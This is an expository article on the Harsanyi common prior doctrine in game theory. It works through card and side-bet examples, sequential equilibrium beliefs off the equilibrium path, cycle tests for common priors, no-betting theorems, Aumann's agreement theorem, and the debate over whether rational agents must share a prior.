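# The Harsanyi common prior doctrine and its local versions for information sets off the equilibrium path

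## Game trees, information sets and beliefs

The Harsanyi doctrine holds that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. It is named after John Harsanyi, who worked out in 1967–68 how to analyse games whose players lack information about one another. Game theorists usually start from this doctrine when they ask whether two people who see the same unexpected move, and have the same information about it, may draw different conclusions. If the players thought the move possible, the doctrine implies that people who start from the same probabilities and learn the same thing should end up agreeing. The question is harder if they thought the move impossible, because Bayes' rule does not define probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero. What replaces the rule there matters, because what people would conclude from an unexpected move helps determine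 whether anyone makes it.

### Trees, chance moves and information sets

A game tree is a diagram of every way a game can go. It starts from a single point, branches wherever a player has a choice, and stops at end points, each with a payoff for every player.

A textbook by Bonanno (2015) gives a small example. Somebody shuffles three cards, one black and two red, and puts them face down. Adele looks at the top card without showing Ben, then tells him either that it is black or that it is red. She may be lying. Ben guesses the colour. Adele pays him $9 if he is right, and he pays her $9 if he is wrong.

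No player decides which card ends up on top, so game theorists represent the shuffle in the tree as a move by a fictitious player called Nature, who has no payoffs and chooses with fixed probabilities. Here Nature picks black with probability 1/3 and red with probability 2/3. Other kinds of uncertainty can enter a game in the same way. In *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, for example, Rasmusen (2005) has Nature determine whether a firm that might enter a market is strong or weak. Yildiz (2022) points out in *Graduate Game Theory* that the usual definition of a game assigns one set of probabilities to Nature's moves for all players, and so already assumes a common prior, the formal version of the Harsanyi doctrine.

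When Adele says "red", Ben could be at either of two points in the tree. Either the card is red and she is being honest, or it is black and she is lying. These two points form an information set, a group of points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Ben has a second information set for when she says "black". Adele also has two, but each contains a single point because she has seen the card. A player must have the same options at every point in an information set; otherwise the player could tell the points apart by their options.

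A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice at each of a player's information sets. Ben's plan has to cover his guess after "red" and his guess after "black", so he has four strategies. "Guess black when the card is black" is not one of them, because he cannot make his guess depend on something he doesn't know. A plan may also involve chance, such as guessing red nine times out of ten. It must include choices even at information sets the player never expects to face, and these sets cause most of the difficulties.

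### Priors, posteriors and Bayes' rule

Before Adele speaks, Ben thinks the card is black with probability 1/3. That is his prior. After she speaks he has a new probability, his posterior, and Bayes' rule takes him from one to the other:

P(black, given "red") = P("red", given black) × P(black) / P("red")

Suppose Ben expects Adele to say "red" whenever the card is red, and to lie half the time when it is black. Then the chance that the card is black and she says "red" is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the total chance that she says "red" is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. Ben's posterior for black after hearing "red" is therefore (1/6) / (5/6) = 1/5. Anyone else who had the same prior, expected the same behaviour from Adele and heard "red" would also have to arrive at 1/5.

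If Ben expects her to say "red" no matter what, he learns nothing from hearing it, and his posterior stays at 1/3. If she says "black", he would have to divide by zero to apply Bayes' rule, because he gave that answer probability zero. The rule applies only to events that had positive probability beforehand, so Bonanno treats zero-probability events as a separate problem, one of revising beliefs rather than updating them.

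### Common knowledge

Players also reason about what other players know, and the number of levels in that reasoning matters. In another of Bonanno's examples, a professor puts a red hat on each of three students. Each student sees the other two hats but not her own. The professor then announces that he did not pick three white hats.

Everyone already knew that at least one hat was red, since each student could see two red hats. Each also knew that the others knew it. But Student 1 did not know that Student 2 knew that Student 3 knew it. She had to allow that her own hat might be white. In that case Student 2, who could not rule out that hers was white too, could imagine Student 3 seeing two white hats. The public announcement removes this doubt. The professor now asks the students in turn whether they know the colour of their own hats. After Students 1 and 2 both answer no, Student 3 can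 work out that hers is red. Without the announcement, no student would learn her colour, however many times the professor asked.

An event is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists normally assume that the game tree and the payoffs are common knowledge among the players.

### Nash equilibrium and the equilibrium path

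A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy does as well as possible against the strategies of the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, described how one list can "counter" another and defined an equilibrium as a list that counters itself.

The card game has an equilibrium in which Adele always says "red" and Ben always guesses red. Ben is right two times in three and gains $3 on average. Adele loses $3 on average, but she can't do better with another plan, because Ben guesses red whatever she says.

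The equilibrium path consists of the positions that play reaches with positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies. In this equilibrium, Ben's information set after "red" is on the path and the one after "black" is off it. The equilibrium still depends on how he plans to respond to "black", even though Adele never says it. If he planned to trust the word and guess accordingly, Adele could say "red" for a black card and "black" for a red one, and win $9 every time. His equilibrium response to "black" makes sense only if he would then think the card at least as likely to be red as black, and Bayes' rule does not determine whether he should.

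In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy only has to be optimal from the start of the game, given the other players' strategies, so it can include a bad plan for a position that is never reached. A player can therefore deter others with a threat that would be irrational to carry out. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) argues that a main reason to care about play off the equilibrium path is to rule out equilibria that rest on such threats.

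### Assessments and sequential rationality

Kreps and Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) makes beliefs part of the equilibrium. It describes an equilibrium by an assessment, which gives a strategy for every player and a belief at every information set, including those off the equilibrium path. A belief assigns a probability to each position the player might be in.

Beliefs make it possible to judge whether a choice is good at the moment the player makes it. For each position in an information set, the player has an expected payoff from there to the end of the game if everybody follows the given strategies. These payoffs are averaged using the player's beliefs as weights. A strategy is sequentially rational if, at each of the player's information sets, no other strategy would give a higher average.

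The comparison has to cover whole plans for the rest of the game, not just the next choice. Bonanno describes a game in which one player moves twice. Given her beliefs, she cannot gain by changing her choice at only one of her information sets, but she can raise her payoff from 1 to 2 by changing her choices at both.

In Rasmusen's market-entry game, one equilibrium depends on what an established firm would believe about a newcomer that entered. The firm earns 50 if it tolerates the newcomer. If it fights, it earns 0 against a strong newcomer and 60 against a weak one. Nature makes the newcomer strong or weak with equal probability, and only the newcomer knows which. In this equilibrium, the newcomer stays out whether strong or weak because the established firm plans to fight. Fighting is sequentially rational if the firm, on seeing an entry, would put the probability of a strong newcomer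 at 0.1, since its expected payoff from fighting would be 0.9 × 60 = 54. If it kept the original probability of 0.5, the expected payoff would be only 30 and the threat to fight would not be credible. Fighting is sequentially rational only if the firm puts the probability of a strong newcomer at 1/6 or less.

Rasmusen finds the belief of 0.1 hard to defend, because it implies that weak firms enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. It is still allowed, because entry has probability zero in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not apply and the modeler may choose the number. Disagreement over beliefs would require at least two observers, and here only the established firm forms a belief.

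### The side-bet game

In a game with three players, player 1 moves first and chooses Out, L or R. Out ends the game. After L or R, players 2 and 3 each decide whether to sign a bet with one another, without knowing whether player 1 chose L or R or what the other has decided. The bet takes effect only if both sign.

| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Out | 2 | 0 | 0 |
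| L or R, and no bet | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| L, and both sign | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| R, and both sign | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Player 2 is in effect betting on L and player 3 on R. Together they lose 1 whether L or R occurs. Player 1 does best if the bet does not take place and worst if it does.

The strategies "Out, sign, sign" form a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets 2 from Out but would get 0 from L or R, because the bet would take effect. Players 2 and 3 never get a turn, so they get 0 whatever they plan to do. Out is still a best choice for player 1 under some uncertainty about the signatures. If the bet took effect with probability *s*, player 1 would expect 3(1 − *s*) from L or R, which is no more than 2 as long as *s* is at least 1/3.

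Subgame perfection rules out some bad equilibria by requiring equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own. It does not help here because player 2 cannot tell the position after L from the position after R, so neither position can start a separate game.

What about sequential rationality? Let *p* be the probability that player 2 gives to L on learning that player 1 did not choose Out. If player 3 is going to sign, then signing gives player 2 an expected payoff of

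*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2

while refusing gives 0. So player 2 signs only if *p* is at least 2/3. Let *q* be the probability that player 3 gives to L. By the same reasoning, signing gives player 3

*q* × (−2) + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1 − 3*q*

and player 3 signs only if *q* is at most 1/3.

Suppose player 2 assigns probability 0.9 to L and player 3 assigns it 0.1. Each then expects a payoff of 0.7 from signing and 0 from refusing, so signing is sequentially rational for both. Given that both sign, player 1's choice of Out is also sequentially rational.

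Players 2 and 3 have the same information about player 1's move, however. Each knows only that player 1 did not choose Out, and this is common knowledge between them. Player 2 can work out that player 3, who is about to sign, must think R is the more likely move. But this gives player 2 no reason to revise its own belief, because player 3 has no information that player 2 lacks.

If players 2 and 3 had to hold the same belief about L, at least one of them would refuse to sign, because no probability is both at least 2/3 and at most 1/3. The bet would then never take effect, and player 1 would abandon Out for a payoff of 3. "Out, sign, sign" therefore depends on players 2 and 3 being allowed to hold different beliefs. Bayes' rule does not restrict these beliefs, since player 1's strategy gives both L and R probability zero, and sequential rationality only requires that choices be optimal given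 the players' beliefs. Whether two players who have seen exactly the same thing may rationally hold beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 depends on what else, if anything, rationality requires.

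## What the Harsanyi doctrine claims and when beliefs fit it

Players 2 and 3 in the side-bet game disagree about a move that neither of them saw. According to the Harsanyi doctrine, rational people with the same information would not disagree in this way. But Harsanyi was working on a different problem, and his formal condition permits their disagreement.

### The regress of beliefs and Harsanyi's types

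Until the 1960s, game theorists studied almost exclusively games in which all the players know the rules, including everyone's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this a serious gap, because people in business, politics and war often don't know what their opponents want or can do. He blamed the slow progress on games without this knowledge on an infinite regress.

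In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on its beliefs about firm 2's costs, because those costs affect firm 2's price. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and so on without end. If we represent each belief as a probability distribution, a second-level belief is a distribution over distributions, and a third-level belief is a distribution over those. Harsanyi acknowledged that Aumann had found a rigorous way to define such objects, but he expected any model that used them to be extremely cumbersome.

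He replaced the sequence with a single variable for each player, the player's attribute vector. It covers whatever the player knows that the others may not, namely his own payoffs and resources and the main features of his beliefs about everyone else. Each possible value of the vector is a "type" of that player. Each player knows his own type but not the others' types, and each type has a probability distribution over the other players' types.

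Suppose each firm is either a low-cost or a high-cost type, and each type gives probability 0.8 to the other firm having the same costs as itself. A low-cost firm 1 then gives probability 0.8 to firm 2 having low costs, in which case firm 2 gives 0.8 to firm 1 having low costs. It gives the remaining 0.2 to firm 2 having high costs, in which case firm 2 gives only 0.2 to firm 1 having low costs. The same reasoning gives the firms' beliefs about each other's beliefs at any level. Battigalli (2003), in *Rationalizability in infinite, dynamic games with incomplete information*, describes types as an implicit and fairly economical way to represent infinite hierarchies of beliefs. In this example, four numbers, one for each type, are enough to determine every level.

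Harsanyi then supposed that there is one "basic probability distribution" over all combinations of types, that every player knows it, and that each type's beliefs follow from it by conditioning. For the two firms, the right distribution gives 0.4 to both having low costs, 0.4 to both having high costs, and 0.1 to each mixed case. The chance that firm 2 has low costs, given that firm 1 does, is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

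With this distribution, Nature can hold a lottery over types at the start of the game and show each player only his own type. The result has the form of a card game in which each player sees only his own hand, so the usual methods apply. Nobody has to believe that the lottery took place. Harsanyi interpreted it as a rough picture of the social process that produces the players, as it would look to an outside observer who had only the information the players share. He also described a version, suggested to him by Reinhard Selten, in which every type is a separate player who chooses a strategy before the lottery selects the ones who play. Selten's version still gives a well-defined game when the types' beliefs don't come from any single distribution.

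That can happen, because Harsanyi's replacement works only if the players' beliefs meet consistency requirements. In the last of the three papers, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he distinguished consistent games, which have a basic distribution, from inconsistent games, which do not. He showed that the distribution in a consistent game is essentially unique. He recommended using a consistent model unless there were special reasons not to, but he also extended his theory to inconsistent games.

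### Common priors on a finite set of states

Many later authors start from a set of states instead of types. A state specifies everything that any player might be unsure about. Bonanno uses states because he finds this simpler, and he explains how to convert either description into the other.

Let Ω be a finite set of states. Each player *i* has a partition of Ω, which divides it into cells that do not overlap. The player learns which cell the true state is in, and nothing more. In each cell π the player has a posterior *t*ᵢ(π, ·), which spreads a total probability of 1 over the states in π. A prior for player *i* is a probability distribution *p* on Ω for which

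*p*(ω) = *p*(π) × *t*ᵢ(π, ω)

for every cell π of that player and every state ω in π. A common prior is a single *p* that satisfies this condition for all the players at once.

The common prior assumption restricts beliefs only because it requires players to share a prior. A single player always has a prior, and usually has many. Any weights on the player's cells give a prior when each weight is spread over its cell in proportion to the posterior. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, describes a player's priors as all the weighted averages of that player's posteriors. Battigalli warns that such a prior is only a technical device and need not represent anything the player believed earlier.

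The definition multiplies by *p*(π), whereas Bayes' rule divides by it. Harsanyi wrote his own condition both ways and pointed out that only the multiplied version keeps a clear meaning when the denominator is zero. But if *p*(π) = 0, then *p*(ω) = 0 too, and the multiplied equation becomes 0 = 0 × *t*ᵢ(π, ω), which holds whatever the player believes in that cell.

The side-bet game is an example of this gap. It can be modeled with three states, Out, L and R. Players 2 and 3 both have the information cells {Out} and {L, R}. In {L, R}, player 2 gives L probability 0.9 and player 3 gives it 0.1. The distribution that puts probability 1 on Out is a common prior for these beliefs, and player 1's equilibrium strategy implies the same distribution. The players' beliefs therefore satisfy the formal condition even though they assign different probabilities given the same information.

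### Three claims under one name

In cases like this, it helps to separate three claims that people associate with Harsanyi. The mathematical claim is that a common prior exists for a given set of beliefs. One can check this with pencil and paper, because it concerns only how the beliefs fit together.

The explanatory claim is that people's beliefs differ only because they have received different information. It concerns where the beliefs came from, so it can be false even when a common prior exists. Two strangers might form their opinions in different ways and still have opinions that happen to fit a single distribution. In the side-bet game a common prior exists, but information can't explain the disagreement.

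The normative claim is that rational people ought to share a prior. Someone could accept this and doubt that real people do. An economist could also assume a common prior because it makes a model easier to solve, without believing that people actually started from one or that rationality requires it.

Aumann's work contains all three. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a theorem about two people that has the common prior as a hypothesis. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, cites the 1976 paper and papers from 1987 and 1998 for the explanatory claim.

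Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, explicitly assumed that all players have the same prior over the states. He noted that some people call this "common prior assumption" the Harsanyi doctrine. He also stressed that players with the same prior can end up with different probabilities because they condition on different information. In his informal version, differences between people's estimates should come from differences in "information and experience".

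Later in the 1987 paper he also made the normative claim that people who have always received exactly the same information have "no rational basis" for holding different probabilities. He acknowledged that the common prior, unlike the rest of his model, does not follow from the Bayesian approach, in which each person assigns probabilities to everything uncertain. Game theorists still argue about whether to accept the common prior.

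Aumann's model starts from priors, whereas Harsanyi started from the beliefs players hold once they know their own types and asked whether those beliefs could all be derived from a single distribution. This is the practical question when we know what people believe now but not how they came to believe it.

### Comparing ratios around a loop

Conditioning on a cell multiplies the probabilities of all its states by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. If a player can't tell two states apart and thinks one of them twice as likely as the other, any prior that gives the cell positive probability must also make it twice as likely. The beliefs in each cell thus determine some of the prior's ratios. Bonanno calls beliefs Harsanyi consistent, or like-minded, when these ratios fit together into a single prior.

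Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, describe a simple arrangement with two players and four states, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose the players have these posteriors:

| Player | Cell | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*w*, *x*} | *w* 1/4, *x* 3/4 |
| 1 | {*y*, *z*} | *y* 3/8, *z* 5/8 |
| 2 | {*w*} | *w* 1 |
| 2 | {*x*, *y*} | *x* 1/3, *y* 2/3 |
| 2 | {*z*} | *z* 1 |

We can find the common prior by giving *w* a weight of 1. Player 1 thinks *x* is three times as likely as *w*, so *x* gets 3. Player 2 thinks *y* is twice as likely as *x*, so *y* gets 6. Player 1 thinks the odds of *y* to *z* are 3 to 5, so *z* gets 10. The weights add up to 20, so the common prior on *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* is 1/20, 3/20, 6/20 and 10/20. Conditioning it on any cell gives back the posterior in the table. For {*y*, *z*}, for example, the probability of *y* is 6/16 = 3/8.

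Other positive numbers in the table would also have given a common prior, though a different one. The links between the states form a line from *w* to *z*, so each new ratio only determines the weight of a new state. The ratios can conflict only if the links form a loop, a route through the players' cells that returns to its starting point. The ratios around a loop must multiply to 1, because a state can't have two different probabilities.

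The shortest loop has two states that neither of two players can tell apart. In the side-bet game, player 2 thinks R is 1/9 as likely as L, and player 3 thinks L is 1/9 as likely as R. Multiplying these ratios gives 1/81, but they would multiply to 1 if both players' beliefs came from a common prior that gave {L, R} positive probability. No such prior can therefore produce these beliefs.

Conflicts can also arise among three players even though any two of them are consistent with one another. Take three states, *a*, *b* and *c*:

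| Player | Cannot separate | Posterior there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* from *b* | *a* 1/3, *b* 2/3 |
| 2 | *b* from *c* | *b* 1/3, *c* 2/3 |
| 3 | *c* from *a* | *c* 1/3, *a* 2/3 |

Player 1 believes that *b* is twice as likely as *a*, player 2 that *c* is twice as likely as *b*, and player 3 that *a* is twice as likely as *c*. Each player recognises the remaining state when it occurs. Any two of the players have a common prior, with weights on *a*, *b* and *c* of 1 : 2 : 4 for players 1 and 2, 4 : 1 : 2 for players 2 and 3, and 2 : 4 : 1 for players 1 and 3. All three together have none, because the ratios multiply to 8 and *a* would have to be eight times as likely as itself. That is possible only if *a* has probability zero, but then *b* and *c* would also have probability zero, and the probabilities could not sum to 1.

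A formula from Hellman and Samet explains why every pair of players in the three-state cycle has a common prior. When no event smaller than the whole set of states can be common knowledge, *n* players with *m* states have at most (*n* − 1)*m* + 1 cells in total. If they have exactly that many, every set of positive posteriors has a common prior. Any two players in the cycle have four cells between them, which is the maximum for two players and three states. All three players together have six cells, one short of their maximum of seven.

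Hellman and Samet show that consistent beliefs are rare when the total number of cells is below the maximum. Any region of possible beliefs, however small, then contains a smaller region with no consistent beliefs. The total is always below the maximum in Harsanyi's own models if at least two players have more than one type and every combination of types is a state. The two firms, for example, have four cells, and the maximum is five. Their beliefs pass the test because the ratios around the loop of four states, 1/4, 4, 1/4 and 4, multiply to 1. But if a high-cost firm 2 gave probability 0.5 instead of 0.2 to firm 1 having low costs, one of the 4s would become a 1, and the firms would no longer have a common prior.

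Rodrigues-Neto (2009), in *From posteriors to priors via cycles*, proved in general that posteriors fit a common prior if and only if they satisfy the equation for every loop. Hellwig (2013), in *From posteriors to priors via cycles: An addendum*, showed that it is enough to check loops of length four or less if every cell of each player overlaps every cell of every other player. The two firms meet this condition, but the three players in the cycle do not, because player 1's cell {*c*} and player 2's cell {*a*} have no state in common.

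The same test can show which beliefs a mediator can induce. In *Constrained Mediation*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2025) consider a mediator who wants two hostile parties to sign a peace treaty. There are four equally likely states. Party 1 can't separate state 1 from state 2, and party 2 can't separate state 3 from state 4. The mediator knows only whether the number of the state is odd or even. For the treaty to have a chance in both halves, party 1 would have to give state 1 probability 1/3, and party 2 would have to give state 4 probability 1/3. No single public message can produce both beliefs, because the mediator is as likely to send a given message in state 1 as in state 3, and as likely in state 2 as in state 4. The ratios around the loop would therefore multiply to 1/4 instead of 1.

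### A bet that everybody accepts

The three players in the cycle would all accept the following bet. Each row adds up to zero, so the bet only moves money among them.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| *b* | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | 2 | −3 |

In *c*, player 1 knows the state and expects to gain 1. In *a* or *b*, player 1 expects 1/3 × (−3) + 2/3 × 2 = 1/3. The same holds for the other two players, with the states rotated. In every state, each player expects to gain at least 1/3, and this is common knowledge. All three would still want to take part if an outsider charged each of them a fee of 0.20.

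Samet proves that a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet whose payments add up to zero in every state and give every player a positive expected gain in every state. He credits the result to Stephen Morris for finite sets of states, and to Yossi Feinberg, who reached it independently for a wider class.

Half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose the players have a common prior *p* and such a bet exists. Player *i*'s expected gain under *p* is the average of that player's expected gains in each cell, weighted by the cells' probabilities. All these gains are positive, so the average is positive too, and the players' expected gains under *p* add up to more than zero. But the payments add up to zero in every state, so the expected gains must also add up to zero, which is a contradiction.

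To prove the other half, Samet uses geometry to construct a bet whenever there is no common prior. With three states, a probability distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of *a*, *b* and *c*. In the cycle, player 1's priors form a line from corner *c* to the point on the opposite side that stands for the posterior (1/3, 2/3). The other players' priors form similar lines from corners *a* and *b*. Each pair of lines crosses at that pair's common prior, but the three lines have no point in common. If two players' sets of priors do not meet, a line can be drawn between the sets. This line defines a payment that has positive expected value for one player and negative expected value for the other, whatever each of them knows, so the second player will take the opposite side. Samet extends the argument to any number of players.

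The theorem does not rule out the bet in the side-bet game, because it rules out only bets from which everyone expects a gain in every state. In Out, players 2 and 3 both know that the state is Out, so they can't both expect to profit there. Suppose player 3 promises to pay player 2 one unit in L, player 2 promises to pay player 3 one unit in R, and nobody pays anything in Out. Each of them expects to gain 0.8 in {L, R} and nothing in Out.

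Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, call a bet agreeable if everyone expects a gain in every state, and acceptable if nobody ever expects a loss and somebody expects a gain in at least one state. The bet between players 2 and 3 is acceptable but not agreeable. By a theorem that Hellman and Pintér credit to Morris, a finite set of beliefs admits no acceptable bet exactly when it has a common prior with full support, meaning it gives positive probability to every type of every player. Players 2 and 3 have a common prior, but it does not have full support.

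In infinite models, even full support is hard to define. Hellman and Pintér show that the absence of acceptable bets still corresponds to a kind of consistency among the players' beliefs, but that in general no single distribution or set of distributions can represent this consistency. They therefore prefer the term "consistency of beliefs" to "common prior."

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann's 1976 theorem states that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal.

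To prove this, call the event *A* and the posteriors *q*₁ and *q*₂. Let *M* be the smallest event that is common knowledge in the true state. *M* consists of whole cells of person 1, and also of whole cells of person 2, because anybody with a cell partly outside *M* could be unsure whether *M* had happened. Since it is common knowledge that person 1's posterior for *A* is *q*₁, it must be *q*₁ in every one of that person's cells inside *M*. For each such cell π,

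*p*(*A* and π) = *q*₁ × *p*(π)

Adding these equations over all the cells in *M* gives *p*(*A* and *M*) = *q*₁ × *p*(*M*). The same steps for person 2 give *p*(*A* and *M*) = *q*₂ × *p*(*M*). If *p*(*M*) is positive, then *q*₁ = *q*₂.

People with a common prior can disagree a great deal when their beliefs are not common knowledge. In the four-state example, when the state is *w*, player 2 gives *w* probability 1 and player 1 gives it probability 1/4. Player 2 knows player 1's belief, but player 1 can't tell whether player 2 gives *w* probability 1 or 0, so player 2's belief is not common knowledge.

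The proof also depends on assumptions that Aumann did not state in the theorem. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four. Three of them require the two people to commonly know which distribution is their common prior, that both of them update it by conditioning, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it.

The theorem also cannot detect every inconsistency. It doesn't help with the three-state cycle, where *M* contains all three states. In *c*, player 1 knows the state and therefore gives every event probability 0 or 1. Player 1's posterior can be common knowledge only if it is the same in {*a*, *b*}, which happens only if the event is certain or impossible. The bet still exposes the inconsistency, because it requires common knowledge that everyone expects to gain, but not of how much.

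A conversation between two people can also reveal that they lack a common prior. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, study pairs who repeatedly tell each other the probability they give to a fixed event. They provide a criterion that sometimes lets an outsider rule out a common prior from the dialogue alone, without knowing anything about the pair's private information.

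Players 2 and 3 in the side-bet game don't contradict Aumann's theorem, even though they have a common prior and their disagreement is common knowledge once player 1 has chosen L or R. The last step of the proof divides by the prior probability of *M*, which here is {L, R}, and their common prior gives {L, R} probability zero. If they shared a prior that gave {L, R} even one chance in a million, they would have to agree on the probability of L.

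## Arguments for and against a common prior

Aumann's agreement theorem assumes a common prior, so it can't show that people have one. The usual argument that they do has three premises. First, rational people with the same information hold the same beliefs. Second, each person's present beliefs come, by conditioning, from beliefs at some stage before anyone had private information. Third, everyone had the same information at that stage. If all three are true, people's beliefs at that stage were identical, and that shared distribution is a common prior for their later beliefs.

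Two firms that each know only their own costs have different information now, so an argument that they share a prior needs all three premises. In the side-bet game, players 2 and 3 already have the same information about player 1's move when they decide whether to sign, so the argument that they must agree about L and R needs only the premise that rational people with the same information have the same beliefs.

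### Same information, same beliefs

Most economists take their account of rational belief from the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 Savage listed axioms that a rational person's choices should satisfy, and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility, with a particular utility function and particular probabilities that both come from that person's own choices. No axiom compares one person's choices with another's, so two people can satisfy all of them and still assign different probabilities to the same event. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, therefore finds no reason in Savage's theory to expect agreement.

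Morris (1995) asked in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* why economists treat tastes and beliefs, the two halves of Savage's theory, so differently. They don't usually ask why one person prefers coffee and another tea, but if one person gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, they look for a difference in information.

One possible answer is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. Tomorrow's weather will support one of the two forecasts better than the other, whereas no event will show that coffee is better than tea. But this does not show that today's evidence supports only one probability of rain. A defender of the doctrine therefore needs some standard of rationality beyond Savage's axioms. Wanting one is understandable, since *Rationality of Belief*, a critique of the Bayesian approach, concludes that the approach is neither sufficient nor necessary for beliefs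 to be rational.

According to Hédoin, Harsanyi believed that rationality fixes the probabilities a person should use in a given situation, and proposed criteria such as simplicity and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart. In the side-bet game, this principle would give L and R probability 1/2 each, so players 2 and 3 would each expect to lose 0.5 by signing, and both would refuse.

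Hédoin doubts that such criteria work for events that depend on what people do. We may be able to agree on the chances in a lottery, although even then we have to believe that it is fair. But suppose Ann wants the right probability for something that depends on Bob's choice. Bob's choice depends on his beliefs, so the criteria lead her to the right answer only if Bob uses them too. She therefore needs a belief about whether he does. If she doubts it, she has no reason to expect the criteria to bring her beliefs into line with his.

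Many economists defend the common prior on practical grounds. They worry that a modeler who may choose a different prior for each person can explain any behaviour. Hédoin replies that the same complaint applies to utilities, which economists do allow to differ. The assumption also only weakly restricts any finite number of levels of beliefs about beliefs. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considered finite models in which the players' priors differ but give positive probability to the same states. For any such model and any fixed number of levels, he proved that some model with a common prior has exactly the same beliefs up to that level. So if we asked people what they believe, what they think others believe, and so on for ten levels, their answers could not refute a common prior unless their priors differed on which states are possible.

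Evidence from markets is also ambiguous. If traders share a prior, a stranger's willingness to bet against you is information, and purely speculative trade should not happen. Hédoin counts the amount of trading in financial assets as evidence against a common prior. But *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* lists several other possible causes of this trading, including bounded rationality, a lack of common knowledge, and costs and errors in passing on information.

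### Whether there was an earlier stage

Sometimes people actually had the same information at an earlier time. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, describe two firms interested in a tract of land that may contain oil. Each firm may take one soil sample. From published experiments, both know how likely oil is and how the samples depend on the amount of oil. A common prior describes the firms' beliefs before the samples come in, when they have the same information.

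Usually, though, people enter a game with beliefs about one another that did not come from any known procedure. A modeler can still build a set of states from these beliefs, as Harsanyi did with types. Dekel and Gul point out that this construction gives each person's probabilities conditional on that person's information, but not a prior. It also adds states that nobody thinks are real.

Suppose some statement is true and two people both know it, but neither knows whether the other does. The model needs four states:

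| State | The statement | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | true | knows it | knows it |
| *b* | true | knows it | does not |
| *c* | true | does not | knows it |
| *d* | false | does not | does not |

The real state is *a*. Both players know that the state is not *d*. The model includes *d* only because player 1 thinks the state might be *b*, and in *b* player 2 would think *d* possible.

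Aumann argued in 1987 that people with the same information would have the same beliefs. In state *a*, player 2's information is the cell {*a*, *c*}. Dekel and Gul ask how player 1 could receive that information. She knows the statement in *a* but not in *c*, so she would have to be unsure whether she herself knows it. They conclude that a common prior makes sense only when the earlier stage is real, as with the oil samples or an auction whose bidders come from a population with a known distribution of tastes. They have no such objection to assumptions about the actual state, such as common knowledge there that everyone is rational. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, answer the objection with local versions of the assumption.

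Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, applied similar reasoning to the main theorem of Aumann's 1987 paper, that rational players with a common prior play a correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which each player's action is a best choice, given what it implies about the others' actions. In an example of Hédoin's, Ann and Bob each choose C or D. Each gets 4 if both choose C and 0 if both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chooses D gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose their common prior gives probability 1/3 to each combination except both choosing D. If Ann chooses C, Bob is equally likely to choose C or D, and either action would give her 2.5 on average. If she chooses D, Bob is certain to choose C, and she gets 5 instead of the 4 that C would give her. The same holds for Bob, so the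 distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

This prior gives a probability of 2/3 to Ann's choosing C. Gul considers two readings of such priors. On the first, the prior is what the players believed at an actual earlier time, so Ann must once have been uncertain about her own choice, and Bob need not have had the same prior. On the second, the model describes only what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the priors are "artifacts of a notational device". Gul cannot see what it would then mean to assume that the priors are equal, or what we would learn from the theorem.

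Aumann replied in the same year. The reply, as Hédoin sets it out, considers a whole family of possible information structures for the same players and states. Whenever the family contains one structure, it also contains every structure in which some players know less. Aumann makes two assumptions about the players' beliefs:

- If two players have the same cell, they have the same probabilities in it.
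- If one player learns more and the others learn nothing new, that player updates by Bayes' rule and the others' probabilities stay the same.

These assumptions imply a common prior. In the structure where nobody knows anything, all players have the same single cell, containing all the states, and so the same distribution. When player 1 receives her information, she conditions the shared distribution on it, while player 2's beliefs don't change. The same holds when player 2 then receives information. Each player's final beliefs therefore come from conditioning the same distribution.

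Aumann stressed that the stage at which nobody knows anything need never have happened. In his view, any set of axioms depends on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". Savage's theory also requires people to have preferences among imaginary choices. This answers the complaint that no earlier stage took place well, because a common prior can be a fact about how present beliefs fit together, as the test with ratios around a loop shows.

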